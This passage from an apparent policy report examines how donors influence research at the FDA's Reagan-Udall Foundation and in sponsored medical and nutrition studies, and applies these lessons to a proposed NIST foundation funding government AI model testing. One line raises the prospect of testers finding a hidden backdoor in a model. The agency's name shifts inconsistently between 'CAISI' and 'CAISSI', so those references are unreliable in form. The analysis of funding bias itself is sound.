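The FDA foundation's annual report lists the dinner's sponsors but not how much each gave. The CDC Foundation does disclose how much its donors give, and the FDA foundation's own 2009 bylaws had committed it to posting the amount of every donation online. The sponsors included Takeda and PepsiCo, which each had an executive on the FDA foundation's board.

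### Drug safety studies that companies pay for

In 2008 the FDA was leaning towards letting the foundation develop its new system for spotting harm from drugs already on sale. In Vivo Blog reported that companies hoped this would give them a say in the system's design, while Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to keep them from analysing Medicare data. The FDA instead built the system, Sentinel, through its own contracts. The foundation's IMEDS programme followed in 2013. Pfizer sponsored the IMEDS pilot, according to the FDA's *Introducing IMEDS*.

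*IMEDS Policies and Procedures* (Clary, 2023) sets out how a study works. A company, charity, patient group or foreign regulator proposes a question and agrees to pay. The foundation's research director checks that the data can answer it and that the study would serve public health. Under the rules, the foundation tells the FDA about the study, but the FDA is explicitly not a "gatekeeper". Insurers and health systems then run the same computer program on their own patient records and send summary results to a centre at Harvard Pilgrim, which also runs Sentinel's operations. The centre combines the results and hides any count below 11 to protect patients' privacy, as a speaker explained in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Introduction to Innovation in Medical Evidence and Development Surveillance (IMEDS)* (2024).

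The sponsor helps choose the study's details, including which diagnosis codes count as a side effect and how long to follow patients. These choices can matter as much as the choice of outcomes did in the alcohol trial. But the sponsor can't suppress the results. The research director decides when they are final, and the foundation's chief executive settles disputes. The sponsor sees the report at least 30 days before the foundation posts it online, and longer if a regulator or journal has yet to act on it.

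Regulators chose the questions for IMEDS studies in 2025, although on paper whoever pays does. The FDA or its European counterpart had required each of that year's studies after approving a drug. Merck paid for a study of its diabetes drug ertugliflozin, and AbbVie for studies of risankizumab, its drug for psoriasis and bowel disease, in pregnant women. This makes the 39 per cent share in the table much less worrying than it looks, because the companies were paying to answer regulators' questions about their products.

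This system works poorly for dangers that no regulator has asked about, because a company has little reason to volunteer for a study that might find harm in its own drug. Patient groups have more reason to sponsor one but usually have less money, and none sponsored an IMEDS study in 2025.

### When the FDA paid for its own review

The foundation's money can also come from the FDA itself. In July 2022, after a shortage of baby formula, FDA Commissioner Robert Califf asked the foundation to have outside experts review the agency's food and tobacco programmes. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, and Jeff Stier of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance attacked the plan in the Washington Examiner article *The FDA tasks the Reagan-Udall Foundation with a whitewash review*. They pointed out that the FDA was paying, that Califf sat on the foundation's board (the commissioner has a seat but no vote)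 and that former FDA leaders led both reviews. They predicted that the reviews would recommend more money and powers for the agency, as Califf wanted.

They were partly right, since the food report did call for more funding from Congress. But it also criticised the FDA, and Nosh covered it under the headline *FDA's Human Foods Program Lacks Vision, Leadership*. The panel had heard from more than 350 people and organisations, and its call for more money may have been correct.

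The limits on what the panels could examine are better evidence of the FDA's influence. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Expert Panel Completes Operational Evaluation of FDA's Human Foods Program* (2022) notes that the FDA's requested scope left out cosmetics and dietary supplements. According to the foundation's *Operational Evaluation of FDA's Tobacco Program*, the tobacco panel examined how the FDA reviewed applications and enforced its rules, but tobacco policy was outside its remit. Miller and Stier had mainly complained about the FDA's approach to less harmful alternatives to cigarettes, much of which is policy. The FDA therefore got a frank review, but one that covered less than its critics had raised. The same could happen if CAISSI asked a NIST foundation to review its testing.

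### The conflict policy and a cancer roundtable

In 2025 BeOne, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, Lilly and Merck, which all sell cancer drugs, paid for a roundtable on improving large international cancer trials. The foundation invited drug companies, trial sites, research organisations and cancer nonprofits, and published the recommendations.

The gift was clearly allowed, since modernising drug development is part of the foundation's mission. The board says it reviews every donation above $250 and rejects those that pose a conflict of interest. Regulated companies' "other projects" brought in a total of only about $350,000 in 2025, so this one probably qualified for the shorter outside review that the 2009 bylaws allow for small projects.

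The roundtable is harder to reconcile with the promise to give the FDA no policy advice. Most of the recommendations were practical, such as common contracts for trial sites and less duplicated training. But the participants also wanted scientific principles for how representative a trial's patients should be, and a shared understanding between regulators and researchers of the standard of care for particular cancers. Both affect the evidence a company needs for approval. The foundation could fairly reply that the ideas came from the participants and that the FDA is free to ignore them. But its annual report describes its work as "informing the Agency's decision-making", and the policy does not explain how that differs from advice.

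Something similar happened in 2026. The biotechnology trade association BIO, which had sponsored the previous year's awards dinner, took part in a roundtable between industry and the FDA, and the foundation published detailed recommendations from it in June, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *News and Events*. The acting FDA commissioner spoke at the foundation's public meeting in July. Afterwards, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *FDA Leadership Provides Revised Priorities at Reagan-Udall Foundation Annual Board of Directors* (2026) that companies might use the combined resources of the foundation and the FDA to find opportunities for new products. Donors can pay to put a subject in front of the regulator, which is a mild form of agenda bias, but none of this shows that a donor bought a decision. DeLauro's fear that the foundation would lower the FDA's standards remains unproven.

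### How far CAISSI resembles a regulator

CAISI can't approve or ban a model, and developers sign its testing agreements by choice, so it belongs with the research agencies under Grifo's distinction. A developer would feel less pressure to donate than a drug company awaiting an FDA decision.

But CAISI's findings could still seriously harm a developer's business. A government report that a model has a hidden backdoor, or gives real help with a cyberattack, could drive away customers and persuade lawmakers to restrict the model. DeLauro's worry about standards also applies, perhaps more strongly than it did to the FDA, because NIST is a measurement agency. If developers paid for the method everyone uses to judge whether a model is dangerous, a lenient method would help all of them.

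CAISSI also lacks a protection that the FDA gets from its legal power. A drug company unhappy with the FDA's questions must answer them or risk losing its market, whereas an AI developer can stop cooperating with CAISSI. The FDA can also order a company to study a danger that the FDA has chosen, and most of the company money at the Reagan-Udall Foundation pays for such studies. CAISSI cannot order studies, so developers' money at a NIST foundation would be voluntary, like the 7 per cent of Reagan-Udall's income that came from companies' other projects and dinner sponsorships.

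## How funding can steer questions without dishonesty

Few of the disputed gifts to the health foundations left evidence like the alcohol trial's emails, perhaps because there was nothing incriminating to record. Philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models in which a company's money changes what scientists or the public believe, even though every scientist is honest and nobody takes orders. The models help explain how this can happen, but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

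### Paying for methods that suit the donor

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts with a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs could worsen the problem and kill patients, and his group tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and others tested whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less. Drug companies chose to fund researchers who used the quick measure. When one of these researchers, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts.

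The researchers who kept their funding published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. The quick measure became standard even among scientists without company money. Then a large randomised trial published in 1989 found that the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. DeLauro feared the same kind of error when she objected to the FDA foundation's work on biomarkers.

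Morganroth had held the same views before taking company money. Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. A company finds researchers whose existing methods favour its product, pays them to do more research, and otherwise leaves them alone.

In their computer model, 20 scientists compare a drug with no treatment. The success rate is 45 per cent with the drug and 50 per cent without it, but the scientists don't know this. Each measures success slightly differently, so their measured rates vary around the true ones. In each round, a scientist runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option seems better, looks at colleagues' results, and revises their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence.

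There is also a 2 per cent chance in each round that one scientist leaves. The newcomer who takes the empty place copies the method of someone already there. The chance of copying a particular scientist equals that scientist's number of trials divided by the total for everyone the newcomer could copy, so productive scientists train more successors. The company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.

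In a smaller version that can be worked by hand, suppose four scientists each run 60 trials of the drug per round. Two use a lenient measure that shows success in 55 per cent of patients, and two use a strict one that shows 35 per cent. The company pays for 60 extra trials by each scientist using the lenient measure. For simplicity, assume everyone tests the drug and every result matches the average.

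| Round | Lenient trials | Strict trials | Success rate this round | Success rate over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 120 (2 scientists) | 120 (2 scientists) | 45% | 45% |
| 1. Company funds the lenient pair | 240 (2) | 120 (2) | 48.3% | 47% |
| 2. A strict scientist retires and the newcomer copies the lenient method | 360 (3) | 60 (1) | 52.1% | 49.1% |
| 3. The other strict scientist retires | 480 (4) | 0 | 55% | 51% |

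In round 2 the three remaining scientists run 300 trials between them, 240 of them using the lenient method, so the newcomer has an 80 per cent chance of learning that method. Without the company's money the chance would have been 67 per cent. By round 3 nobody is left to teach the strict method, and the pooled evidence wrongly favours the drug over no treatment. If the same two people had retired but the company had given no money, the running total would have been 48.8 per cent, which still correctly favours no treatment.

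The full simulations show the same pattern. The more the company spends, the less likely the community is to settle on the better option. Varied methods make that even less likely, because they give the company more to choose from. If everyone measures success in the same way, the company gains nothing by choosing whom to fund.

Public money can add to the bias. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that funds anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. In the hand-worked example, it would fund only the two lenient scientists, who passed the threshold because of the company's funding. The agency did much better when it ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity. CAISSI could face the same problem when choosing contractors by their track record. To correct for it, CAISSI would need to know who had paid for their earlier work.

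A company can probably win more easily in the model than in reality. The model assumes that the company knows exactly how each scientist's method is biased, whereas a real company has to infer this from published work. It also assumes that nobody invents a new method or criticises a colleague's. In the real case, researchers who had taken industry money helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs. But by then doctors had prescribed the drugs for years, and a community that has stopped using a strict method may take even longer to notice its mistake.

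Technology researchers can also choose among defensible methods. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the statistical standards used in studies of Meta's platforms. In one internal study of benefits to well-being, researchers accepted results that would arise by chance up to 10 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. In joint work on the 2020 election, Meta and outside researchers used a stricter standard and dismissed an apparent effect on votes for Trump that would have passed the looser one. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide how many attempts a model gets at a task. A donor who knew which testers allowed fewer attempts could fund those testers without asking anyone to change a result.

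### Choosing which honest results people see

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a company that doesn't influence the scientists. The scientists compare an established option, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new option. They hear from some of the scientists and also from the company's propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that happen to favour the old option.

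Misleading results often arise by chance. If the new option works 55 per cent of the time, a scientist who tries it ten times has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing fewer than five successes. With 20 such studies, the propagandist can expect about five misleading results. In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

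Each round, the policymakers' belief in the truth is multiplied by two factors, one above 1 for the scientists' evidence and one below 1 for the propagandist's selection. If the product is below 1, belief falls, and it falls further the longer the scientific debate lasts. Policymakers do better when they hear from more scientists or when the difference between the options is large. Large studies also protect them, because with 1,000 trials in each, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way.

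The company can also run its own studies and publish only those it likes. With a fixed budget, its best strategy is to split the money among the smallest publishable studies, because small studies produce more flukes. A NIST foundation could also publish selectively, since the bill would not require it to release the results of tests it pays for. But a developer could share results selectively without donating, by quoting the reassuring reports and ignoring the rest. A few large tests would give it fewer results to choose from than many small ones.

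Weatherall and colleagues present their model as showing what could happen, and rely on historical evidence to show that tobacco companies did behave this way. The policymakers in the model are unusually trusting, since they never discount the propagandist's evidence and they count a study twice if they hear of it from two sources. When the researchers removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence on the policymakers but could still mislead them.

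### Accurate answers to a convenient question

*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) presents a more recent model of agenda bias. Coca-Cola paid for research on exercise and obesity, much of which may have been sound. Inactivity does contribute to obesity. But if people learn that it matters more than they thought, and their view of how common obesity is stays the same, they should conclude that some other cause, such as sugary drinks, matters less.

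In one of the paper's examples, a learner believes a population is 80 per cent likely to drink a lot of sugary drinks and 80 per cent likely to be inactive, which implies about an 84 per cent probability that obesity rises. The learner then finds out that inactivity alone makes a rise 90 per cent likely, and both causes together make it 95 per cent likely. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent with neither cause. To keep the overall figure at 84 per cent, the learner must now believe that sugary drinks alone make a rise only 50 per cent likely. The learner has reasoned correctly from accurate research, but may now be wrong about the drinks because nobody supplied equally good evidence on them.

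Tobacco companies supported correct and important research linking asbestos to lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies similarly direct research towards users' behaviour and away from product design. They cite a Facebook study that attributed political polarisation more to users than to the company's algorithm.

This reasoning applies to AI when two causes are rival explanations for the same harm, such as a malicious user and a badly trained model. It applies less well to separate dangers, because good evidence about cyberattacks is no reason to think biological weapons are less likely.

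### A restricted gift in numbers

To see how much a gift could change a test body's agenda, suppose the body has $10 million of public money, about what Congress gives CAISI, and spends $2 million on each of five questions. A donor then gives $10 million. The table shows what happens to the two questions the donor prefers and to the other three.

| Case | Two preferred questions | Other three | Preferred share |
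|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | $4m | $6m | 40% |
| Restricted gift | $14m | $6m | 70% |
| Restricted gift, public money halved | $12m | $3m | 80% |
| Restricted gift, all public money moved to the other three | $10m | $10m | 50% |
| Unrestricted gift, spent equally | $8m | $12m | 40% |
| Unrestricted gift, public money halved | $6m | $9m | 40% |

If public money stays the same, a restricted gift doesn't reduce funding for the other questions. But halving the public money leaves the other three questions with half of what they had, even though the body's total budget has grown from $10 million to $15 million. With an unrestricted gift and the same cut, those three would together get $9 million, more than they started with.

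The body can also protect its agenda by moving its own money away from the donor's preferred questions. If the restricted gift is no more than about $6.7 million, the body can return those questions to their original 40 per cent share. Above that, the gift alone exceeds 40 per cent of the new total, so the body can only reduce the imbalance. A donor could prevent any such shift by requiring the body to maintain its existing spending on those questions.

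The number of expert staff may matter more than the amount of money. Suppose that the body has 20 expert evaluators, four for each question, and can't hire any more. If it divides them in proportion to funding after the restricted gift, 14 will work on the preferred questions and six on the other three, down from 12. The other three questions lose half their staff even though their funding hasn't fallen. An unrestricted gift would leave the staff where they were and buy them more computing power. A gift that supplied additional specialists would also avoid the problem, which is the best argument for the fellowships that supporters of a NIST foundation propose.

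### Whether gifts displace public money

Economists' estimates of how governments respond to private gifts vary widely. *Government free riding in the public provision of higher education* (Sav, 2012) uses data on more than 1,000 American public colleges to estimate that each dollar of private giving reduced state funding by 83 cents on average, and by 71 cents at research universities. Comparable estimates were 45 cents for the 1960s and $1.07 for the 1980s.

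An earlier study, *Private Giving Crowding Government Funding in Public Higher Education* (2010), put the average at 43 cents. It also found that when private gifts rose, states gave more to two-year colleges and those offering master's degrees, whereas the later study found large cuts at both. Similar studies with such different results are a poor basis for predicting what Congress would do.

Nonprofits in general may not face this problem. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, analysed their tax returns over time and found no evidence that private donations affected government grants. Government grants did attract donations, especially to younger charities, perhaps because donors took a grant as a sign that an unfamiliar organisation was sound. Congress might therefore attract donors to a new NIST foundation by funding it adequately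 from the start.

None of these studies covers a small federal testing centre, but their range is a useful check on the example above, where halving the public money means losing 50 cents for each donated dollar. If the loss were 43 cents, the preferred questions would receive 78 per cent of spending. If it were 83 cents, they would receive 91 per cent, and the other three questions would share about $1 million.

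Governments can also design a programme so that public and private money rise together. Texas offered state matching funds for private gifts to eight public universities, and their donations rose by 37.2 per cent a year compared with universities outside the programme, according to Inside Higher Ed. But matching can strengthen a donor's influence if the public money must go to whatever the donor chose. In the example, a full match for the restricted gift would put $24 million of a $30 million budget into the donor's preferred questions. That is the same 80 per cent share as when appropriators halve the public money, though the other three questions would keep their $6 million.

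### Guessing what donors will pay for

A body that has to raise money may change its agenda before any donor appears. Suppose its experts value one test at 10 and another at 6, but expect a 20 per cent chance of finding a donor for the better test and an 80 per cent chance for the other. Proposing the better test has an expected value of 2, against 4.8 for the weaker one. A conscientious director would therefore propose the weaker test, but would choose the better one if public money were guaranteed for either.

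*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares the technology and tobacco industries, argues that scientists who needed grants would probably have adjusted their questions once they knew what tobacco companies wouldn't fund. The paper infers this from the scientists' incentives and doesn't measure it. The alcohol trial is more direct evidence, since officials designed a pitch around what companies wanted to hear. The CDC Foundation asks whether it can raise money for a project before approving it, which makes guessing what donors will fund a routine step. The NIST bill would require a plan to become self-supporting, which would make such guesses hard to avoid.

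Fear of losing a donor can also keep a poor project going. *Patriotic Philanthropy?*, a legal study of gifts to government by Lemos and Charles, describes a philanthropist's plan in 2001 to spend about $50 million on a mansion for the mayor of Washington, D.C. The mayor was unenthusiastic but thought that refusing would be "political malpractice". Officials spent two years trying to add neighbouring parkland that many people thought unnecessary. The donor withdrew anyway and gave the property to the Salvation Army.

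Lemos and Charles worry less about gifts that a government seeks for its own projects, because officials keep control of the agenda. That is right if officials chose the project before considering who might fund it. If they chose it because they expected a donor to like it, the donor has influenced the agenda, even though the paperwork will show a government initiative. Disclosing the gift would not reveal the better project they could have proposed instead.

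### When donors would have little influence

The influence of donors with opposing interests can partly cancel out. In the mid-twentieth century the sugar industry funded research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar. A NIST foundation might similarly attract both AI developers and philanthropists worried about losing control of AI. But opposing donors protect only the questions at least one of them cares about. If two donors each gave $5 million for a different pair of the five questions, those four would gain, and the fifth would fall from 20 per cent of spending to 10 per cent. Donors' influence would not cancel out where they agree, as rival developers might about a lenient testing standard.

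Unrestricted gifts are safer, and federal law already makes them the default. Lemos and Charles note that gifts to the government go to the general treasury, and that an agency needs special permission from Congress to accept money for a particular purpose. The statutes behind the health foundations give that permission. Even an unrestricted gift can influence the agenda if the recipient hopes for another one next year, so a single large endowment would be safer than annual donations of the same total value.

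A donor whose priorities match the public's does little harm by restricting a gift, and a donor can have better priorities than the government. In the early twentieth century, Southern states put their school money into schools for white children. Northern philanthropists, most prominently the Rosenwald Fund, were right to steer public policy by paying to build schools for Black children, which the states eventually took over. With AI it is harder to tell whether a donor is correcting the agenda or distorting it, because experts disagree about which dangers are most urgent and CAISSI's remit doesn't rank them. If CAISSI published its own ranking before seeking money, outsiders could at least see which tests the donors had moved up the list.

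## Comparisons of sponsored and independent research

Formal models can show how money might influence research, but measuring how often it does requires comparing many studies with different funders. Drug trials are the best source of such comparisons because thousands of them address similar questions and most published reports name the funder.

### Results and conclusions in medical studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review of 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. Lundh and colleagues wrote it for Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence. The 75 papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

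The review gives its findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of company-sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The table also gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data.

| Feature of the study | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
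| Results on harm favour the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

At a ratio of 1.27, if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would too. The gap was slightly wider for conclusions, and sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the bias probably entered when researchers wrote up their findings. The figure for harm is nearly useless because it rests on four papers and is consistent with a large difference in either direction.

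Standard checks on study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients at random or following them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment). An auditor relying on these checks would have missed the bias.

The review's search for papers ended in 2015, and later evidence is more mixed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85 per cent of industry-funded trials met their main goal, compared with 67 per cent of the rest. But the difference was no longer statistically significant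 when the researchers separately analysed trials against another drug and trials against a placebo or no treatment.

A study of heart disease trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates in Cardiovascular Trials*, found no link between industry funding and the size of a treatment's effect. Only 12 per cent of the trials had no industry funding, so the study could easily have missed a link.

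Sponsored and independent writing seem to differ more when the work depends more on the author's judgement. UCSF (2019) describes an analysis of articles on tobacco harm reduction, the idea that smokers should switch to less dangerous products such as e-cigarettes. Articles without industry money were evenly divided, while industry-funded ones favoured the idea. AI evaluation probably involves more judgement than a drug trial but less than an opinion article. A tester can count how often a model completes a task, but has to judge how dangerous a partial success is.

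### Whether companies just back winning drugs

A company may pay for trials of drugs that it already expects to succeed. The Cochrane review can't rule this out, because the sponsored and independent studies often tested different products. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

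Oostrom's main analysis covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine sponsored by its maker, for example, 47 per cent of patients on the drug responded to treatment, against 31 per cent on a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a gap of 2 points. The difference between the gaps, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship on this drug's results.

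Across all the trials, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker was the sponsor. This figure comes from comparing the same drugs with the same rivals, so it can't be explained by companies choosing stronger drugs to test and weaker rivals to test them against. Companies did make such choices, so the sceptical explanation is partly right.

Trials were not randomly assigned to funders, however, so an unrecorded difference in how the funders ran them could still explain part of the effect. Sponsored trials also tend to come earlier in a drug's life, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by just under a fifth. For antipsychotics alone, the effect was not statistically significant.

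Most of the bias seems to have arisen after the trials ended. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the effect shrank, because companies were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. Differences in dose, trial length or choice of patients explained little of the effect. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, described an example in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Internal documents about trials of gabapentin for nerve pain showed that the sponsor had left a cluster of statistically insignificant results unpublished. In some of the trials, a significant outcome had replaced the one the researchers had planned to report.

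Registration appears to help. Since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before it starts, and Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after that date and among registered trials. Other things changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Still, a public register of planned tests would be a cheap safeguard for a NIST foundation. A developer donating through a foundation would have less control over publication than a drug company has over its own trials, so the 49 per cent figure may overstate the danger.

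The sponsorship effect was 83 per cent when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, in which rival companies often had opposite interests. It was 39 per cent for pairs of drugs that also had trials without company funding. AI developers compete just as directly, so a donor's influence may be strongest in a test that ranks its model against a competitor's.

### Which questions companies pay for

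Registering a test doesn't affect which tests a funder chooses to support. Agenda bias is also harder to measure, because a researcher has to classify the topics of many studies and find out who paid for each. A review led by Alice Fabbri, summarised in the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), found 36 articles that had tried to study it.

Nineteen of the articles compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour topics that lead to products it can sell. Medical companies mostly fund work on drugs and devices. Food companies prefer to fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than whole diets. Another seven articles used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries to study how companies shaped whole fields. The last ten reported what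 researchers said about their experience. Researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied, commercial work. Researchers disagreed about whether industry should help set the research agenda, and those who accepted its money were more likely to approve.

Prevention, or the product itself, often goes unstudied. Bero told the National Academies workshop that gambling companies tend to fund research on the psychology and genetics of addicted gamblers. Tobacco companies had similarly promoted the idea that smoking addiction was genetic. *Rebalancing commercial and public interests in prioritizing biomedical, social and environmental aspects of health* adds that most studies of Parkinson's disease look at genetic risk without considering exposure to environmental hazards. But public funders and scientists may have their own reasons for preferring genetics, so this imbalance is weak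 evidence of corporate influence.

Poor disclosure limits what such studies can find. Fabbri's team first looked at 334 nutrition studies, but too few declared food industry money for a useful comparison. For *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda* (Cambridge University Press), the team then searched the websites of ten large food companies, but only Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre gave enough detail. Their projects had produced 204 publications, of which 41 per cent were about physical activity and 22 per cent about particular nutrients. The figures fit the suspicion that Coca-Cola wanted to draw attention away from sugary drinks. But the analysis had no comparison group of independent studies, and it covered only the two most open companies.

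Researchers also disagree about how much industry money changes universities' agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites several studies that found no significant distortion. It also points out that surveys can miss influence that scientists don't notice, and that studies of direct sponsorship can miss effects on scientists who never took company money.

### How sugar producers helped write a public research plan

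In 1966 the National Institute of Dental Research, part of the NIH, began planning a programme to eliminate tooth decay within a decade. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) traces the sugar industry's role through 319 documents kept by a chemist who advised the industry's research foundation.

That foundation knew by 1950 that sugar damaged teeth. It looked for ways to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake", and later helped fund research on a vaccine and on an enzyme to break up plaque. A standard test of how much decay each food causes threatened the industry because sugary foods would probably have had the worst results.

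In October 1969 the institute's steering committee met to choose research priorities. The same month, the industry's foundation convened its own panel on tooth decay, which included eight of the committee's nine members. The only committee member not on the panel was a scientist who had singled out ordinary sugar as especially harmful. The foundation then sent the institute a report on promising research.

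Kearns and colleagues compared that report line by line with the institute's first call for research proposals, issued in 1971. Of the call's 274 lines on priorities, 110 copied or closely paraphrased the industry's text, and 78 per cent of the industry's report ended up in the call. The call left out the food test, although nobody had opposed it at the institute's workshop the year before.

Several of the chosen ideas failed. Mouth rinses containing the enzyme did not work in people as they had in animals, and the institute stopped its trials of phosphate food additives. Fluoride treatments and protective sealants did better. The institute did not begin developing a food test until 1977. Basil Bibby, who had served on the steering committee, wrote in 1990 that without the institute's support no American researchers had enough money to do significant work on the question.

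The copied text is strong evidence that the industry helped write the plan, but weaker evidence that it changed the institute's position. A month before the two groups met, the institute's scientific director had told the industry that eliminating sugar was "not practical as a public health measure". Officials may have used the industry's text because they already agreed with it. Kearns and colleagues had only one collection of industry papers and could not interview the people involved. They describe no gift to the institute, so a rule on donations would not have helped.

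The same method could reveal agenda bias in AI testing. If a NIST foundation published donors' proposals alongside its own test plans, outsiders could see how much of the proposals had ended up in the plans.

### Coca-Cola's contracts with universities

A sponsor can also gain influence through the contract for a study. In 2016 Coca-Cola published principles under which the researchers it funds have "full control" of their studies and the company cannot prevent publication. In *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) checked these promises against the company's contracts. U.S. Right to Know filed 129 freedom of information requests and received 87,013 pages, which included five agreements with four American and Canadian universities. All five predated the principles, but Coca-Cola said its earlier research had followed them too.

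The agreements varied, and the table shows the main powers that at least one of them gave the company.

| Subject | What Coca-Cola could do | Limit on the power |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Comment on papers before researchers submitted them | Researchers could reject comments, except about confidential information |
| Publication | Withhold consent to papers that would appear before the final report | Consent was not meant to cover a paper's content |
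| Delay | Hold up a paper to seek a patent or protect business interests | 120 days in one agreement |
| Cancellation | End a study without giving a reason | 15 days' notice in one agreement |
| Data | Demand data and unfinished work after cancelling | Some agreements covered only confidential information |

The last two powers matter most in combination, because a company that disliked the early results could cancel the study and collect the data before anyone published. Steele and colleagues found no case of Coca-Cola doing this. The company did end an exercise programme at the University of South Carolina, apparently without telling the researchers why, but no evidence links that decision to their findings. These clauses are common in commercial research contracts, and some have legitimate uses, such as ending a study when the researchers fail to deliver the work.

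Researchers can sometimes negotiate better terms. Coca-Cola's draft agreement with the University of Toronto would have let the company "approve (or reject)" anything the university said about the grant. The researcher, John Sievenpiper, objected that this was "very restrictive for being an 'unrestricted grant'". After a long exchange of emails, the company agreed instead that both sides would consult each other in good faith. But this is only one case, and Sievenpiper already had a relationship with the company. A small test centre that badly needed a developer's money or computing power would be in a weaker position.

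According to the BMJ (2019), Coca-Cola replied that it has no right to prevent publication and doesn't make funding depend on results. None of the five contracts mentioned a desired result. Even so, a researcher who knows the sponsor can cancel at any time has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

The South Carolina agreement is especially relevant to a NIST foundation because Coca-Cola made it with a nonprofit that accepts donations for the university. A resulting paper described the money as "unrestricted", although the university's head of research compliance had written in an email that the studies were not. Coca-Cola kept its powers even though the money went through a foundation, and the paper's readers had no way of knowing this. Steele and colleagues want journals to publish funding agreements alongside papers. The NIST bill would require the foundation to disclose restrictions on gifts,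 but it is unclear whether a right to comment or cancel would count as one.

### Charities, foundations and AI tests

Lundh and colleagues compared industry-funded studies with studies funded mostly by governments or nonprofits. Because the review groups these funders together, it can't show whether charities influence results less than companies do. Governments aren't neutral funders either, and ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* describes a review of how their involvement can threaten research integrity. Oostrom's design partly avoids this problem, since an academic or official who wanted an impressive result would usually have no reason to prefer one company's drug over another's.

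The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a charity, funded the Coca-Cola study and, according to the paper, had no say in it. U.S. Right to Know's largest donor was the Organic Consumers Association, which had given $554,500. The contracts are authentic regardless of who paid to obtain them, but donors' views may help explain why the group investigates food companies and not, for example, organic farms.

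Most of the comparisons also concern companies that paid researchers directly or ran the studies themselves. A foundation that passes money from a donor to researchers could reduce the donor's influence, but it does not always do so. The money for the alcohol trial, MACH15, went through FNIH, and the design still suited the donors. Five tobacco companies funded research through the Center for Indoor Air Research. According to Bero, none of its peer-reviewed projects focused on second-hand smoke. They covered subjects such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air. The centre also funded work on second-hand smoke for use in court, but without peer review.

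The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a more encouraging example. The Environmental Protection Agency and car makers share its costs. David Michaels, a public health professor at George Washington University, told the National Academies workshop that this balance made it a good model for using industry money. CAISI and a NIST foundation could copy the arrangement only if Congress paid a comparable share.

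A comparison like Oostrom's for AI would need many tests of the same model for the same capability, by testers with different funders. Some of the drugs Oostrom studied stayed in use for decades, which gave rival funders time to test them, but AI developers often replace a model within months. Two testers may also allow a model different tools or numbers of attempts, so their results could easily differ for reasons unrelated to funding.

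## Experiments on who pays the tester

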